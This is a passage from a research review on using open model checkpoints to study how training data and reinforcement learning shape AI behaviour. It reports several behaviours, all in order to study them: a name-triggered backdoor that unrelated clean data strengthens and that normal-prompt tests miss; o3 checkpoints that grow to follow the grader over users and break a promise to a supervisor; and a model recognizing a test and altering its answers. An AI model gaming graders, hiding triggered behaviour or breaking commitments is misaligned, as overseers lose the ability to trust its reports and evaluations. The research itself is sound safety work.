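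They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. More training on the original 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, and neither did training on the mixture with all the names removed.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first set of lists leaves the model unable to tell what the German tendency goes with. Every example contains both a number task and the name Michael. Training tends to link the tendency to the task, which is the more prominent feature, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as:

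share of the trait that appears = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

P is the number of examples that carry the trait, and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean text to 1 for clean text of the same kind. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 trait examples alone, 76% after adding 100,000 matching clean examples, and still 3% if the added clean text is unrelated.

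The effect was smaller in a test closer to real safety concerns. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction asking for reward hacking. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the team replaced four fifths of the examples with ordinary answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the reward-hacking instruction but stayed at about 4% under the normal one, so a tester who used only normal prompts would have missed the change.

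Clean data can therefore weaken a planted behaviour, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on how closely it resembles the planted examples. Influence estimates have a related limitation because they hold the rest of the data fixed. The team did not test pretraining, so the result may not extend to it. Its language experiments fine-tuned two small models, one of which learned the German behaviour without any clean data when trained on 50,000 examples.

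If the effect occurs in larger training runs, a developer can't show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone. The developer would have to train one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the batch, then compare them on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the batch.

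## Which alignment questions the released models can and cannot answer

Researchers can answer a causal question if it specifies a change to the training data and they have a comparable model trained without that change, a way to measure the outcome, and enough runs to know how much the outcome varies by chance. Most AI safety questions are less specific than the question of whether one batch of training data is harmful. For example, "Did this model learn to deceive people from the internet?" doesn't specify any text to remove.

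Most releases have too few runs to reliably detect the effect of a change in training. The number needed depends on how large the effect is compared with the typical spread between seeds. If the effect is three times the spread, three or four runs with the change and as many without it give roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect equals the spread, the same chance requires about 17 of each.

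Hubble partly avoids this problem because each perturbed model was trained on thousands of texts with randomly assigned duplicate counts. This helps answer questions about how models treat individual texts, but each run still provides only one observation for questions about the whole model, such as whether it deceives its users.

The table applies these requirements to seven questions. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

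| Question | Comparison needed | Release that supplies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a safety-test score reflect recall of the test? | Questions inserted in the training data against questions left out at random | Hubble, for ordinary benchmarks | Inserted copies raise ordinary benchmark scores; open for safety tests |
| Did a disposition exist before post-training? | The same test at each stage from base model to assistant | Olmo 3 | Testable, with little work so far |
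| Which documents produced a behaviour? | Retraining without a group of documents | Pythia, using its data order and checkpoints | Feasible for large groups, rarely for one document |
| Does removed knowledge stay absent? | Filtered and unfiltered models, both trained further | O'Brien and colleagues' models | Disputed |
| Does text about AI change how an assistant behaves? | Different pretraining text, then identical post-training | Tice and colleagues' models | Large effect on multiple-choice answers; unknown for long tasks |
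| Does early placement protect a private document? | The same texts inserted early or late | Hubble's timing runs | Yes on average at 1 billion parameters; no guarantee for a single document |
| Does more RL make a model favour its grader? | Checkpoints from an RL run, plus matched runs with different training | Olmo 3, for before and after RL only | Yes in one private run; no in one test of Olmo 3 |

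Hubble provides a method for measuring whether seeing a safety test in training changes a model's answers to it, but its inserted questions come from ordinary benchmarks. Researchers could insert a random half of a safety test into the last part of a training run and compare the model's answers on the two halves. A model might also behave well because it recognizes the situation as a test, even if it has never seen the question. Inserting articles that describe the test without quoting it would help check for this.

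It is hard to tell whether a disposition predates post-training. A base model often doesn't answer questions the way an assistant does, so a change in its score after post-training may only mean that it has learned the format. Tice and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with different pretraining but the same post-training. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic calls the starting point in such comparisons the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", meaning the safety-relevant properties that a model already has when heavy RL begins.

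Anyone with the right documents can teach a filtered model the removed knowledge again, so researchers cannot settle whether it will stay absent. They can instead measure how much more text the filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to reach a given score on held-back questions. They would have to repeat the test with differently scaled weights, since Rosati and colleagues showed that scaling alone can change how fast a model relearns.

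### Following one model through reinforcement learning

Many current worries about AI concern RL, but the Pythia and Hubble models were only pretrained, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. One worry is that RL teaches a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

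The team, from the safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and manuals. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers double quotation marks in program code and that users prefer single ones. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. The measure is then:

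gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when users prefer them

A large positive gap means that the model's code follows the grader's preferences. The documents describe only what the grader and users like, never how AI models respond, so the models had no example to imitate. Naming both preferences also matters, because if the documents had mentioned only the grader's, a model might have inferred that users probably like the same style.

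Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers used four sources of preferences (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), which make six pairs. With three features of coding style and two directions for each, they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all. They tested each model on 14 sets of coding tasks.

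The average gap grew during RL for every pair that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the other pairs, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to all documents about what an authority wants. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets, and the results were mixed on the other two.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then received a task it could finish only with that tool.

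| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before any fine-tuning, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though those same documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task. A separate test about falsifying reports gave a similar pattern.

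This study compares two copies of a model at each of several checkpoints. The copies differ only in their documents, so the difference between them is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the model's behaviour. The effect grew across checkpoints, which shows that something about this RL run increased it. The cause could be the amount of RL, the kinds of task or mistakes by the grader, but the study can't distinguish between these because it had no second run that varied one of them. The team also examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the trend.

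Outsiders can't repeat the study on o3 because OpenAI has not published the model's weights, its intermediate checkpoints or the tasks and graders used in the run. An OpenAI researcher also carried out most of the fine-tuning. Others can try the method on open models, as Højmark and colleagues did. They compared gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has released, with a version that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

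### Open checkpoints from post-training

Among the open suites, Ai2's Olmo 3 is the most useful for studying post-training. Ai2 published the models produced by each stage: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL. It also released 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL directly from the base model, with separate runs for maths, code, instruction following and a general mixture.

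In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger who writes as vigji applied the o3 method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL, and the effect did not replicate. The code, documents and all test outputs are public, so this result is far easier to check than the one for o3.

The two results can both be right. Olmo 3's RL may have been too short to produce reward-seeking, or its graders may have left less to gain from it. The invented documents may also not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. A null result is most convincing alongside a positive control, such as a version of the same model deliberately trained to seek reward. If the method detects reward-seeking in that version but not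 in the released model, the documents are probably not the reason for the null result.

### Why RL spreads traits that nobody rewarded

To explain a trend like the one in o3, researchers need to know why RL makes some traits more common when the grader doesn't look for them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait of a model's output, the change over one training update is:

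change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If each output either has the trait or lacks it, and a share p of outputs has it, this becomes:

change in p = p × (1 − p) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by ω = 1.1 and of the others by ω = 0.975. The share that agrees rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.125, or 2 percentage points. If only 0.1% of answers had agreed at the start, the same difference in ω would have raised the share by about 0.01 points, and if none had agreed, the share would have stayed at zero.

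How common a trait is when RL begins depends on earlier training, so pretraining pairs can help researchers study RL. Researchers could put two models that differ only in some of their pretraining text through the same RL and see whether a trait that starts out rarer in one model also spreads more slowly in that model.

Soubki and colleagues did matched RL runs on a small scale. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Most prompts came with a hint, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A control condition had no hints. Each condition had three seeds, and for each seed the underlying problems were the same in every condition.

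The models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The grader had never rewarded agreement itself, but agreeing with the hints became more common because it often led to the right answer.

The team also found that the Price equation closely tracked the measured change. This is largely to be expected, because the equation is true by definition and uses the model's probabilities from after the update. It can account for a past change, but it can't predict a future one without a separate theory of what the update will do. The evidence about causes comes from the comparison between hint conditions.

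*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework that does make a prediction. With total compute fixed, more varied RL should favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had earlier proposed a similar hypothesis using a simpler mathematical model.

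Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, all on one kind of coding task. Each update can reinforce both a trick that works only on that kind of task and a general habit of working out what the grader checks. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be reinforced only 10 times, but the general habit can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

But doing what the user asked also works across environments, and if the graders are accurate, varied training might strengthen that habit just as much. A good test would therefore vary both the number of environments and the quality of the graders. Researchers could start from Olmo 3 before RL and train copies on one, ten or a hundred kinds of task for the same number of updates, with graders that are either accurate or sometimes reward cheating. Five seeds for each combination would take 30 runs. Comparing the grader with users on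 three features of coding style, in both directions, would require six fine-tuned models per run, or 180 in all. The runs with a single kind of task should use a different one for each seed, so that the result doesn't depend on one task's peculiarities.

Ai2's separate RL runs for maths, code, instruction following and a mixture would allow a first look at the effect of variety without new training. However, Ai2 did not design them for this purpose, and a difference between them could come from the subject instead of the variety.

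Running several seeds per condition would be essential. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran RL 60 times on the same 2-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts in the same order and two versions of a question asking the model to score its own answers. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, while others wrote like party loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Runs would probably vary less with a fixed grader than they did with a model's own scores, but one run per condition would not be enough to measure how much.

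### From small models to frontier models

Pythia's largest model is small by current standards. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 34 times as many parameters and trained on about 50 times as much text, so its training took roughly 1,700 times as much computation. Whether results from Pythia and Hubble apply at that scale depends on the kind of result.

The best candidates for extrapolation to frontier models are trends that have already held over a wide range of sizes. These include the growth of memorization with model size and duplicate count, the recency effect, and the near-constant number of planted documents that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor. Frontier models also begin by learning to predict text, which gives some reason to expect these trends to continue.

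Forecasts about particular passages or questions were much less accurate. Pythia's smallest model did not memorize four fifths of the passages that its largest one did, and even repeated runs at a single size got different benchmark questions right. If a smaller model doesn't reveal a particular patient's records, a developer can't assume that a frontier model won't.

Averages can also shift with scale, because a larger corpus dilutes each document while a larger model learns more from each one. To predict the net effect for a frontier model, outsiders would need to know the model's size and how much data it was trained on, and companies often keep both secret.

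Findings are least likely to transfer for behaviour that small models can't produce. A Pythia model that scores around chance on MMLU can't work out what an unseen grader is checking, so studying its checkpoints can't show when that kind of reward-seeking begins. Small models still seem useful for studying simpler parts of the process, since a 500-million-parameter model in the hint experiment learned to rely on a shortcut that its grader never rewarded directly.

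Frontier developers could test the memorization trends on their own models without publishing the weights. They could repeat Hubble's random insertions with harmless invented texts, varying the number of copies of each text, and report how often the finished model reproduces them at each number of copies. The insertions would add little to the cost of training because they take up so little of the data.
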